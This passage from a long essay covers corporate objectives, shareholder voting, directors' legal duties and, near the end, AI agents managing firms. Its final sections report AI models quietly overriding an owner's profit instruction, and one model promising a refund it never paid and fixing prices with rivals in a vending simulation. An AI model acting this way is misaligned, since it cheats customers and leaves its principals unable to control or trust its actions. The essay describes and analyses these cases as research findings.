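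Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the manager wants the dirty process, he can first hold a vote between the gift and the clean process, which the gift wins, and then one between the gift and the dirty process. If he wants the clean process, he can start with the dirty process against the gift, which the dirty process wins, and then put the clean process against the dirty one. Either way, he can truthfully say that a majority of shareholders backed his plan over the last remaining alternative.

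A points system doesn't avoid the problem. If each owner gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, all three plans get three points. If Emil then decides he dislikes the orphanage and moves the gift to the bottom of his list, clean gets four points, dirty three and the gift two. Clean is now ahead of dirty, even though no owner has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

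The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that such faults are unavoidable. Suppose there are at least three options, and one wants a method that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for the group. Arrow set three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
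2. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
3. No single member's preferences always prevail.

No method meets all three conditions. Majority voting does not produce a consistent ranking for Dina, Emil and Farah, and the points system breaks the second condition.

In *The Origins of the Impossibility Theorem*, Arrow recalls coming to this problem through companies, when he noticed that firms typically had many owners. This seemed harmless if one ignored time, since the owners would all want the most profit. But owners with different expectations about the future will disagree about which investments are best, so the combined preferences of even shareholders who want only money might form a cycle.

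The theorem shows that no method is safe for every set of preferences shareholders might have, but a particular group may still avoid getting stuck. A choice between two plans can't produce a cycle, and a cycle is unlikely if the only conflict is between profit and a single social concern. Once the manager discards any plan that is both dirtier and less profitable than another, the remaining plans form a line from the most profitable to the cleanest. If each owner has a favourite point on that line and likes plans less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite wins. The orphanage caused trouble because it added a second concern that the owners weighed differently.

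The theorem also uses only owners' rankings of plans, not how strongly they prefer one plan to another. If one could measure what each plan was worth to each owner in dollars, one could add up the figures for each plan and choose the plan with the largest total. But owners would have reason to exaggerate, and a dollar may mean more to a poor owner than to a rich one.

### Whether owners should be alike

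These difficulties are smaller when the owners are alike. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1996 that this is an advantage of giving shareholders the votes. As Hart and Zingales report his argument, shareholders' financial interests are relatively similar because they all care strongly about profit. If the dyers owned the works instead and had to decide which vat to shut down, those who worked the red vat and those who worked the blue one would want different things. They might argue for months, or the larger group might exploit the smaller.

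Hayden and Bodie observe that legal scholars have repeatedly used Arrow's theorem in a similar way, to justify giving votes to shareholders alone. The argument is that shareholders want the same thing, so their votes are unlikely to produce a circular ranking of the options, whereas giving workers or customers votes too would introduce conflicting aims.

But limiting the vote to shareholders helps only to the extent that they are alike. The kettle buyer, the hotel-keeper and the fund with a stake in the rival are all shareholders, and they disagree about money. A company owned mostly by diversified funds may have more similar owners than one owned half by its founder and half by her customers. Hansmann's argument is therefore better understood as a case for similar owners than as a case for shareholders as such.

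Differences among shareholders count against shareholder welfare as a goal. If owners have similar financial interests but disagree about social questions, asking them about those questions gives up the advantage of their similar interests. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, market value might be justified as a second-best objective. They say they can't rule this out, but without evidence that preferences differ that much, they still favour shareholder welfare.

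I don't think the possibility of voting cycles rules out combining shareholders' wishes into one objective. Maximizing market value instead doesn't always avoid disagreement, because shareholders can disagree about that too when the company has market power or some markets are missing. Cycles matter most for companies that face many unrelated moral questions. If a company has one large externality and two ways of dealing with it, voting can't produce a cycle, and the remaining question is what the shareholders would vote for.

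### What people say they want from companies

*What Do Shareholders Want?* includes a survey from the autumn of 2023 on how 436 Americans from a roughly representative panel would vote as shareholders. About 47 percent of them owned stock, directly or through funds and retirement plans. The rest imagined owning $100 worth.

Each person chose between setting prices to maximize profit and setting them lower, which would cost the company $1 million but benefit consumers. The benefit started at $64 million and changed with each answer, so that eight questions narrowed down the amount at which the person was indifferent between the two options. Someone who is indifferent when consumers gain $2 million values a dollar for consumers half as much as a dollar of profit, a weight of 0.5.

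Only 7.3 percent of people always chose profit. The median weight on consumers' benefit was 0.44, so the median person would give up 44 cents of profit for $1 of benefit to consumers. Among people who owned stock, the median was 0.27. The weights varied widely, and about 42 percent of people had a weight above 1. Most of those people chose to benefit consumers every time, however small the benefit.

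The people surveyed had no money at stake, so the figures may overstate what they would give up. According to the paper, voters in real shareholder votes also have little at stake, because one vote hardly ever decides the result. A more serious limitation is that the survey counted each person once, whereas companies count shares. In a separate group of people who owned stock and had taken part in an earlier finance survey, the median weight was only 0.08, and 19 percent wanted companies to pursue only profit. The results across these groups support the claim that few people want companies to pursue only profit, but not the claim that shareholders would give up a lot of it.

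The survey also asked about giving up profit for a cleaner environment, with the same choice of amounts. Stock owners had a median weight of 0.27, the same as for consumers, but the median for the whole sample was 1.33.

In the two-process case, a voter chooses the clean process only if the weight she puts on the damage is above 5/6. The table shows the dirty process's profit minus the weighted damage, which she compares with the clean process's $100.

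| Median weight | Score of the dirty process | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44, everyone, on consumers | $123.60 | Dirty |
| 0.27, stockholders, on the environment | $133.80 | Dirty |
| 1.33, everyone, on the environment | $70.20 | Clean |

The first row may not apply to the people downstream, because they aren't customers and there is no reason to assume that voters care about the two groups equally. Shareholders buy things, so a lower price benefits them directly. *What Do Shareholders Want?* estimates this effect by comparing how much stock different households own with how much they spend. The richest tenth of Americans by income own about 71 percent of stock and do about 22 percent of the spending, so a completely selfish member of that group with a diversified portfolio would put a weight of about 0.31 on consumers. The stockholders' 0.27 could therefore reflect their own interest in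 lower prices as much as generosity. In contrast, a shareholder who lives nowhere near the river gains nothing from clean water except the knowledge that other people have it.

The environmental figures are closer to the case, but they aren't an exact match either. The question described reduced exposure to pollution and lower carbon emissions, which some people may have expected to benefit from themselves. It didn't mention a particular group the company was harming. Someone might think a company owes more to people whose water it has polluted than to the public at large, or, like Friedman, that both are the government's responsibility.

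On these figures, the median person in the sample would have the dye works use the clean process but the median stockholder would not, which matters for the argument about whose welfare counts. This result fits better with Hart and Zingales's 2017 model, in which a shareholder feels responsible for the damage only in proportion to her holding, than with their later one, in which small shareholders with even slight concern for others vote for the cleaner plan. But one survey of hypothetical choices is weak evidence for either model.

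Investors' actual purchases are also evidence. The same paper reports that Riedl and Smeets found in 2017 that some investors accept lower returns to hold socially responsible funds, partly for the sake of their reputations, and that Hartzmark and Sussman found in 2019 that money left funds with low sustainability ratings. Several teams have also tested in the laboratory what investors will give up for features of an investment other than its return. Such studies are evidence against the claim that all investors want only money. They are less informative about how a company should be run, because a person may avoid a polluter's shares to avoid being involved in the pollution, or buy them and still vote against it.

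Funds that let their investors direct the votes should eventually provide better evidence, since the choices affect real companies. These choices will still need careful interpretation, because investors who pick a ready-made policy are limited to what the fund offers, and those who never respond may be content with the fund's judgment or may not have opened the message. The survey's method could help, because a fund can ask its investors how much profit they would generally give up to avoid a given amount of harm, then apply their answers to proposals they have no time to study.

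People also misjudge what others want. When survey respondents were asked which policies would win a shareholder vote, the median prediction was that shareholders would put a weight of only about 0.02 on consumers or the environment, far below what most people said they wanted themselves. If managers make the same guess, they may choose the dirty process because they believe nearly all their shareholders want it, even though many shareholders would vote against it.

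## What company law requires and what firms in fact pursue

A manager may believe the law forbids him to give up some profit for a cleaner river, even if he thinks his shareholders would accept the loss. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care on behalf of those they serve. Countries differ on whom directors must serve, and their courts seldom enforce the rule.

### Two American judgments

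The best-known American statement of the duty is in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10 percent. In the year to July 1916 the company made almost $60 million, and it held about $54 million in cash and bonds. It had paid $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915, but Ford now said it would pay no more for the time being. He planned to double the factory, build a smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The company could have sold all its cars at the old price, and the judges estimated that the price cut would cost it at least $48 million.

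In Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. (1919), Henry Ford's testimony gave the Michigan Supreme Court the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. The court answered that a business corporation is run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but not a different end. It said that directors could build a hospital for the company's workers, but could not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense.

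The judges' orders were much milder than this language. They made the company pay a large dividend, since it would have had nearly $30 million left even after paying for the whole expansion at once. But they refused to stop the expansion, because "the judges are not business experts" and a company must often plan far ahead. They also left the price of the car to Ford.

Lawyers dispute the importance of the famous passage, partly because the cash alone would probably have justified the dividend. Rhee (2023) calls the passage gratuitous. Hart and Zingales quote the law professor Lynn Stout, who dismissed the whole decision as an oddity with little relevance to company law or practice. Ford may also have been less generous than he sounded. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its new River Rouge factory.

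Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, took a similar view in eBay v. Newmark in 2010. The case concerned craigslist, a website for mostly free classified advertisements. eBay had bought 28.4 percent of it in 2004, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, and Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest. The two men feared that eBay would gain control after they died and their heirs received their shares, so they adopted a poison pill to prevent it. In the opinion, which the Delaware Courts publish, the judge found that the pill served no proper corporate purpose, and he cancelled it along with an issue of new shares.

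The judge reasoned that Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen a for-profit company and accepted eBay's money, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. But he let them keep a change to director elections that weakened eBay's vote, and he did not order them to charge for more advertisements.

In both cases a minority shareholder sued a majority that had openly said it wanted something other than profit, so the duty protected one owner against another. If all the shareholders wanted the company to be generous, nobody would have reason to sue, and neither judgment shows that a court would intervene. Ford put himself in that position later in 1919 by buying out the other shareholders.

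### Whether the company's interest is the shareholders' interest

In Delaware, directors owe their duty to "the corporation and its stockholders", a phrase that could mean one beneficiary or two. Laster (2024), a judge of the Court of Chancery, explained in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that directors owe this duty to the corporation for the ultimate benefit of its shares. Directors should raise the firm's long-term value, which benefits shareholders because they have the residual claim on it. On this account, the company has no interest that competes with the shareholders' interests.

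Directors may still help other groups if the shareholders gain from it. The Delaware Supreme Court set the limit in 1986, in a case about the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's directors had favoured one bidder partly because he promised to support the price of notes the company had issued. The court held that the directors could have looked after the noteholders before they decided to sell the company, since good relations with lenders might help it later. After that decision, they had to get the best price for the shareholders.

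The court applied the same reasoning to creditors in 2007. When a company is solvent but close to failure, its directors owe creditors nothing beyond what the creditors' contracts provide, even though that is when shareholders have most to gain by taking risks with creditors' money. If the company becomes insolvent, creditors can sue the directors on its behalf, because what remains of its value belongs at least partly to the creditors, but they still can't sue for breach of any duty to themselves.

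In Britain, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way he considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company "for the benefit of its members as a whole", which in an ordinary company means its shareholders. In doing so he must "have regard" to long-term consequences, employees, suppliers, customers, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. The director of a British dye works must therefore consider the people downstream, but he should choose the clean process only if he believes it is better for the shareholders. In Britain too, the company's interest means the shareholders' interest, although founders may state other purposes and creditors' interests count when insolvency is near.

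Section 166(2) of India's Companies Act 2013 also begins with the benefit of the members as a whole. It then adds that a director must act in the best interests of "the company, its employees, the shareholders, the community" and for the protection of the environment. The company and the shareholders are listed separately, so the company's interest is apparently distinct from theirs. A director in India therefore owes something both to shareholders who would gain $50 from the dirty process and to neighbours who would lose $60, but the section doesn't rank their interests or give them weights.

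Canadian law separates the company from its shareholders most clearly. In BCE (2008), buyers had offered the shareholders of Bell Canada's parent company about 40 percent more than the market price. The buyers planned to fund the purchase partly by loading Bell Canada with debt. Its existing bonds lost about a fifth of their value, and the bondholders sued. The Supreme Court of Canada held that directors owe their duty to the corporation, that no group's interests always come first, and that directors should treat everyone affected fairly, as a good corporate citizen would. It ruled against the bondholders because the directors had made a reasonable choice.

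| Place | What directors must promote | Whether the company's interest is separate from the shareholders' |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | The company's long-term value, for the ultimate benefit of its shares | No |
| United Kingdom | The company's success, for the benefit of its members | No, unless insolvency is near or the company has other stated purposes |
| India | The members' benefit and the interests of the company, employees, shareholders, community and environment | Apparently, but the text points both ways |
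| Canada | The best interests of the corporation | Yes |

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places laws on directors' duties along a continuum from shareholder primacy to stakeholder value. It finds that employees have exceptionally limited ability to enforce those duties, even where directors may or must consider employees' interests. The Indian Act, for example, mentions employees as a group, but an individual employee, such as a dyer, can't necessarily take the board to court.

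The laws do word directors' duties differently, but the BCE case suggests that the wording affects directors' decisions less than one might expect. The Canadian directors served a corporation whose interest the law treated as distinct from the shareholders', yet they accepted the deal that paid the shareholders most. They would probably have done the same under Delaware law.

### Why courts rarely enforce the objective

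Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors made a decision honestly, on reasonable information, and in the belief that it was good for the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally, a court won't ask whether the decision was wise. This restraint is sensible because judges know less about running a business than directors do, and directors who had to pay for every honest mistake would avoid worthwhile risks.

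Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which sets out what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which a court applies when someone sues. Suppose the directors of the dye works choose the clean process and give up $50. They ought to do this only if it serves the company's long-term value. But if they say that a clean river will win them customers worth more than $50, a court is unlikely to check the estimate.

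A case about retired employees shows how much discretion directors' legal duty can leave them. Before a company sold one of its two business units for about $700 a share, its directors used the company's contractual right to buy back retired employees' shares at $162.46 each, which left another $60 million for the remaining shareholders. Two retired executives sued and lost. Laster observes that if the directors believed current employees would work harder and stay longer as a result, they could also have let the retirees keep their shares. The business judgment rule would have protected either decision.

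Martin Shkreli defended the increase in Daraprim's price as a legal duty. But even if Delaware law applied, the business judgment rule would have protected a decision to keep the old price, which he could have justified by the company's reputation, as well as the decision to raise it. Legal duty therefore can't explain why he raised the price, although a sincere but mistaken belief about that duty might.

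Hart and Zingales accept that the rule gives managers discretion, but they object that it rewards dishonesty. Costco's managers could stop selling chickens raised with antibiotics if they claimed that the change would pay in the long run, whether or not they believed it. Ford and the owners of craigslist lost in court because they were candid. Managers who have to disguise a social aim as a business plan also can't openly discuss with shareholders how much profit to give up for it.

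This criticism seems right, though it concerns a minority of decisions. Usually nobody can be sure whether fair wages or a clean river will pay in the long run, and a director who says they will may well believe it. The law affects her most when she knows that an action will cost the shareholders money and won't pretend otherwise.

Investment funds, as well as courts, can put pressure on boards. Hart and Zingales note that in 2014 the Supreme Court read the American law on workplace pensions as protecting only financial benefits, so a fund that offered to give up profit for a better world could lose its place in those pension plans. They also found that four of the five largest fund families promised in their voting guidelines to promote economic or shareholder value. The fifth, Fidelity, referred to shareholders' interests without specifying that these were economic. A board may therefore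 aim at market value because the funds that hold its shares have promised their own investors to demand it, even though no judge would force it to.

### One company's value or all the owners' investments

In the previous section's example, a fund that owned parts of two competing dye works didn't want either to win customers at the other's expense. A shareholder of Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, asked a Delaware court to build a general duty on this fact. James McRitchie's argument went as follows:

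1. Directors owe duties to the company's shareholders.
2. Shareholders are investors, and prudent investors spread their money across many companies.
3. The return on such a portfolio depends mostly on how the whole economy does.
4. So directors must not raise their own company's value by harming the economy.

McRitchie alleged that Meta had done this by chasing its users' attention. Meta's own research linked Instagram to mental health problems among teenagers, and the company had not made changes that would have reduced such harms. When shareholders complained, the board cited $5 billion of safety spending, but the company had spent $44 billion buying back its shares in a single year. McRitchie alleged that the motive was that Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled Meta with 13.6 percent of its equity, had most of his wealth in the company, whereas large institutions owned three-quarters of the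 publicly traded shares.

Meta's directors argued that the law required them to manage the company for its own value, and Laster agreed and dismissed the suit in April 2024. He found that Delaware's judges had assumed this for so long that none had needed to say it. He noted that Revlon's directors could not favour the noteholders, even though many noteholders were probably also shareholders. A director serves people as holders of that company's shares and need not consider what else those people own, what they buy or where they work.

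The ruling matters in the two-process case. If the dye works' shareholders also own, in the same proportions, the fishery that the dirty process damages, the clean process makes them richer. But the dirty process makes the dye works itself more valuable, and the directors owe their duty to the shareholders only as shareholders of the dye works, so pursuing the legal objective leaves every shareholder poorer than the clean process would.

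McRitchie's alternative also has serious problems. Directors would have to estimate a decision's effect on the whole economy, and if they held a large stake in their own company, a court might have to check whether the estimate was fair. Serving diversified owners is also no substitute for serving the public, because their portfolios may not suffer at all if the damage falls on people whose losses don't reduce company profits.

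Laster added that founders who find the argument convincing can write a duty to diversified investors into the company's charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) called the outcome unsurprising but argued that the opinion's broad wording cast needless doubt on what boards may choose to do. Boards don't have to reduce harm to their shareholders' other investments, but that doesn't mean they must ignore it.

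### Companies with a second purpose

Hart and Zingales take eBay v. Newmark to mean that a founder could not choose a for-profit company with costly ethical standards. Delaware has since created the public benefit corporation for such founders. Its charter names one or more public benefits, and its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against those benefits and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

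OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the most prominent company to have adopted the form. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) traces how it did so. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose charter ruled out private gain, and Sam Altman said two years later that it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. In 2019 it decided that donations could not pay for its research, so it created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. In October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Microsoft holds about 27 percent, employees and other investors hold about 47 percent, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds the rest.

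The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. It also has a decisive role in safety and security matters, where the mission is supposed to come first. On other matters, the directors have to balance the mission against the shareholders' financial interests.

Suppose the dye works became a public benefit corporation with a clean river as its stated benefit. Its directors could openly give up $50 of profit to avoid $60 of damage, and no shareholder could complain that they had pursued the wrong goal. They could probably choose the dirty process too, if they had honestly weighed the river against the profit and found the profit more important. According to Latsonas, Delaware's courts have not yet said what a proper balance is. Directors who are told to balance profit and the river, but not how much weight to give each, can't use that instruction to rank the two processes. Jensen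 found the same fault in stakeholder theory.

Enforcement is weak as well. If OpenAI's directors neglected the mission, Delaware's attorney general could sue, or shareholders could sue on the company's behalf, but the people it is meant to benefit could not. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the public benefit corporation form gives boards wide discretion and can slip into "greenwashing completely". Patagonia is widely considered one of the most successful companies of this kind.

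The legal form mainly changes which aims directors may openly admit to pursuing. Who appoints the directors probably matters more to what the company does. OpenAI's investors hold nearly three-quarters of its equity, but the Foundation chooses the board. Because directors depend on the Foundation for their seats, they have a reason to take the mission seriously beyond the legal requirement to "balance" interests. This safeguard depends on the Foundation's willingness to use its powers.

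### What large companies say and what they do

The law leaves so much open that one has to look at companies to find out what they pursue. Their own statements are the easiest evidence to collect. In *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, a 2023 working paper, Raghuram Rajan, Pietro Ramella and Luigi Zingales used language-processing software to identify the goals in letters to shareholders from the 150 largest American companies between 1955 and 2020. Letters stated fewer than one goal on average in 1955 and more than seven in 2020. The early letters mostly mentioned profit, market share and customer service. By 2020, almost every company also claimed social and environmental goals.

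A firm with seven goals has an objective function only if someone has specified how to weigh them against one another. The formula for a chief executive's pay contains such weights, and Rajan and his colleagues found that pay still depended overwhelmingly on financial results, although bonuses for social and environmental targets had become more common. They concluded that the evidence fits companies that serve shareholders and treat other groups' interests as a means to that end. Some managers also seemed to announce goals to deflect criticism.

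Companies whose letters stated environmental and social goals tended to start programmes to meet them, which suggests the goals were more than words. But the effect of the programmes was unclear, and a manager who cared only about market value would also choose a programme that costs little and pleases customers.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who are critics of stakeholder governance, examined what public companies did in the two years after their chief executives signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, which promised to serve all stakeholders. Most of the companies that revised their governance guidelines during that period added nothing that improved stakeholders' position, and most kept language that put shareholders first. Directors' pay remained closely tied to share value. Shareholders submitted more than 40 proposals about carrying out the statement, and none of the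 companies that received them accepted that the statement required any change. Bebchuk and Tallarita had earlier asked companies who approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had approved it, not the board. An executive who expected the statement to change the company's direction would surely have asked the board first.

Several signatories answered at the time that they already treated their stakeholders well, so they had nothing to change. The documents can't disprove this, because a company may pay its workers generously even if its guidelines mention only shareholders. Colin Mayer, an Oxford scholar who wants companies to adopt purposes beyond profit, gave a different reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita's earlier work. He argued that the contrast between shareholders and stakeholders is misconceived, because a company's purpose should be to solve people's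 problems profitably. This may be a good account of what companies should do, but it doesn't help predict what they will do when solving a problem costs more than it earns.

More than 30 American states, though not Delaware, have laws that let directors consider employees, customers and communities when someone offers to buy the company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, by Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel, examines more than a hundred sales of companies covered by these laws to private equity firms, which often cut costs after a purchase. The directors could have accepted a slightly lower price in return for a promise to keep a factory open, without fear of breaking a duty to shareholders.

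The directors used their bargaining power to get a premium for shareholders, and often payments or continued jobs for executives. Only a small minority of the agreements contained any protection for other groups, and that protection was mostly cosmetic. This study is the most telling of the four because the directors had the legal freedom to help other groups, a clear occasion to do so and something to bargain with.

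Evidence from company sales may not show how companies behave in general. A sale ends the directors' relationship with the workers, so a board that kept its promises because it needed the workers' trust may stop once it no longer does. The sale would then be weak evidence of how the company behaved before. The sample also leaves out any company whose board turned down a buyer to protect its employees, and a board may have preferred a buyer it expected to treat employees better without writing any protections into the contract. Still, these points give little support to the claim that directors will protect stakeholders when they have discretion, since stakeholders need that protection most during a sale.

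In a study published in 2011, Renée Adams, Amir Licht and Lilach Sagiv surveyed the directors and chief executives of Sweden's public companies. They presented vignettes based on well-known court cases in which shareholders' interests conflicted with those of another group. Respondents said how they would decide and answered a questionnaire about their personal values. Directors who cared more about achievement, power and independence tended to side with shareholders, while those who cared more about the welfare of people in general tended to side with the other group.

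All of these directors worked under the same company law, so the law can't explain why they differed. Adams and Licht later put similar questions to more than 900 directors from more than 50 countries. Directors' choices again correlated with their values, but not with how well their country's law protected shareholders or employees. Directors may behave differently in practice, because being generous in a vignette has no consequences for them, and because they normally decide as a board, where a colleague or a lawyer may change their minds. The buyouts also suggest that directors who sympathise with other groups may not act on it in an actual negotiation.

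Objectives are easier to identify in companies with few owners, because their managers have less reason to hide what they are doing. Hart and Zingales cite a 1998 study by Fiona Scott Morton and Joel Podolny, which found that the owners of private wineries pursued their own satisfaction and not just profit. A person may run a vineyard at a low return because she likes making good wine, but that objective is hers rather than the firm's.

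### Inferring an objective from duties and decisions

A legal duty can set what directors must aim at, but it is poor evidence that the company itself has aims. Under the Canadian rule, directors owe their duty to the corporation, which only requires the corporation to be a legal person, not an agent with interests of its own. Trustees can similarly owe a duty to a newborn baby who is too young to have any aims for the money. Delaware's rule is not evidence that companies lack aims, because a company with aims could still have directors who owed their duty to its shareholders.

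Decisions are better evidence of a firm's objective, though they usually fit more than one. Suppose the dye works gives up $10 of profit in March to prevent $60 of damage, and in June refuses to give up $50 to prevent another $60. It could be trading profit against harm, counting each dollar of damage as worth between one-sixth and five-sixths of a dollar of profit. It could also be maximizing its market value, if each avoided spill brought in between $10 and $50 of business from grateful customers.

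A company may treat its workers well for their own sake or because doing so is profitable. These motives can be distinguished when treating workers well can't increase profits, as in the last decision before a company closes or changes hands. The buyouts are therefore more informative than the letters to shareholders. They count against the idea that the companies were committed to their workers for the workers' own sake. But they don't show that the companies wanted the highest market value either, because the executives were also bargaining for themselves. Jensen and Meckling would have expected both the premium for shareholders and the payments to executives.

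Showing that an aim belonged to the company itself would require different evidence, namely that a policy outlasted the people who adopted it, as the works' policy of buying local indigo did. None of the four studies tracked decisions through such a change of people. The Swedish survey gives some reason to expect that the company's choice will change with its board where no policy covers the question.

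## What an AI agent acting for a company should take the company to want

Suppose the dye works gives part of its manager's job to an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to write text and take actions, such as placing orders. The manager types, "Choose a process for next season, order the dyes and get us a good result." This instruction is incomplete, and it comes from the manager, who is not the company. The agent can also read the company's charter, the board's minutes and the accounts, but it never receives a message from the company itself.

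A new human manager would fill the gap by asking around and drawing on experience of similar firms. The agent fills it with whatever tendencies its training produced, and its developer probably knew nothing about the dye works.

### Authority and loyalty

Courts have long dealt with agents who receive incomplete instructions. In law, an agent agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) discusses two legal ideas that are relevant to software. Implied authority lets an agent do what he reasonably understands the task to require. If the principal tells him to send a document overnight for up to $100 but names no carrier, he may choose a $95 service over a $75 one that he thinks is unreliable. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself. The duty of loyalty requires him to act only for the principal's benefit.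 If the principal gives him $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and he finds them for $9,000, he can't keep the difference.

The business that supplies a software agent can also influence what it does. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds one seller charging $425 and another charging $450, and buys from the second because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. The shopper might never learn of the lower price. A human agent who chose the higher price for this reason would breach his duty of loyalty.

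The threat of penalties keeps many human agents honest, but software can't pay damages. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a specification, a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, rather than applying it to software directly. They ask how engineers could satisfy it. An ordering system that rejects any purchase above $100 enforces a spending limit better than the threat of a lawsuit would. Loyalty is harder to enforce this way, because an order for overpriced dye looks like any other order. Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists have largely left loyalty and conflicts of interest out of their theory of agents, and want developers to train models to respect both.

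At the dye works, the manager is an agent of the company. His instructions to the software count as the company's only if the board has given him the authority to issue them. If the board limits him to purchases below $500, he can't authorize the software to spend $5,000. The software, like the manager, should be loyal to the dye works, even though the manager gives it instructions.

But the software can't learn from agency law what benefits a company. A shopper can say whether she would pay more for faster delivery, but people who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether a dye factory benefits from giving up $50 to keep a river clean.

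### The weights a model starts with

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, measured how one model trades off different groups' interests. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and gave it 1,000 management decisions about wages, prices or spending that benefits society. Each decision had two to five options, with figures for what shareholders, employees, consumers and society would each gain. From the model's choices, Foster and Rawski estimated the weights θ in the formula

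*U* = (θ₁*W*₁^ρ + θ₂*W*₂^ρ + θ₃*W*₃^ρ + θ₄*W*₄^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where each *W* is one group's gain and ρ determines how easily a gain to one group makes up for a loss to another. If ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. They repeated the exercise after telling the model that it worked for a profit-maximizing firm, and again after training it on 10,000 examples in which the most profitable option was always the right answer.

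| Version of the model | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the firm | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.151 |
| Prompt describes a profit-maximizing firm | 0.573 | 0.414 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Extra training on profit maximization | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When it had no information about the firm, the model gave employees slightly more weight than shareholders and gave everyone else much less. Nobody had chosen these weights for a company. Unlike Jensen and Meckling's owner-manager, a model gains nothing from a handsome office, but Foster and Rawski point out that a firm still bears an agency cost if the model weighs these groups differently than the firm does.

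The model's estimated ρ was 0.79, so a weighted sum is a fair approximation. In that sum, a dollar for society had the same weight as about 45 cents of profit. If the same weights applied to the damage to the river, the dirty process would score 0.339 × 150 − 0.151 × 60, or about 41.8, and the clean one about 33.9, so the model would choose the dirty process. The comparison is rough because the experiment offered benefits to society, not damage.

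A company that picked a different model might get an agent with different tendencies. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (August 2025), Ontrup, Bush and colleagues gave a business-ethics questionnaire to five models, 100 times each. One item was "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters." On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 9 (strong agreement), the average answers were 1.81 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.69 for GPT-4o, 2.86 for Mistral 7B, 6.96 for DeepSeek V3 and 7.43 for Llama 3.3.

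These numbers show that a manager can't assume two models will fill the same gap in the same way, but they shouldn't be read as the models' theories of the firm. Llama 3.3 also gave the highest possible score, all 100 times, to the statement that being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do. Nobody could hold that view and also believe that nothing matters if the stockholders are unhappy. Across the five models, answers to related questions were so inconsistent that Ontrup and colleagues had to analyse single items from this questionnaire instead of combined scores. The answers also changed substantially when the researchers told the models to answer as employees of a competitive firm or of a close-knit, family-like one.

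### Telling a model to make money

A company cannot be sure of avoiding these problems by telling the agent to maximize profit. In Foster and Rawski's experiment, that instruction raised the weight on shareholders and nearly eliminated the weights on consumers and society. But the weight on employees rose slightly, to 0.414, so the model still treated a dollar for employees as worth about 72 cents of profit. Even after the extra training, the weight on employees was 0.268.

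In an account published by Ivey Business School, where he works, Foster says he told models to maximize shareholders' profit and assured them that the workers would be comfortable with any of the wages on offer. The lowest wage was therefore the most profitable, but the models didn't choose it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged the instruction and then called it unethical to pay the least that workers would accept. Although some people will think better of the models for this, nobody at the company would have decided to be generous, and a manager who saw only the chosen wage wouldn't know that the agent had set his instruction aside.

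Foster also warns that training a model to care more about profit can change how it treats people in general. His results come mainly from one small model, and larger, newer models may follow such an instruction more closely.

Models have also run small businesses. Desai and Riedl mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in the company's office in 2025. Customers talked Claude into selling at a loss. It also turned down an offer well above cost and filled a snack fridge with tungsten cubes.

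Newer models have made more money, sometimes by cheating. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model. Claude had also promised a customer a refund that it never paid and, in a version with competing machines, had agreed with its rivals to keep prices up.

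The customers weren't real, and the model may have treated the exercise as a game. But the instruction left out two things that people who favour shareholder value usually include. Friedman wanted managers to make money within the law and ethical custom, which would rule out both the false promise and the price-fixing. Shareholder value also refers to the company's market value, not its bank balance at the end of a year. A buyer would pay less for a business whose customers had stopped trusting it, but customers who leave the following January don't affect the year-end balance. A company that wants its agent to maximize something has to specify exactly what, and within which limits.

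### Learning from past decisions

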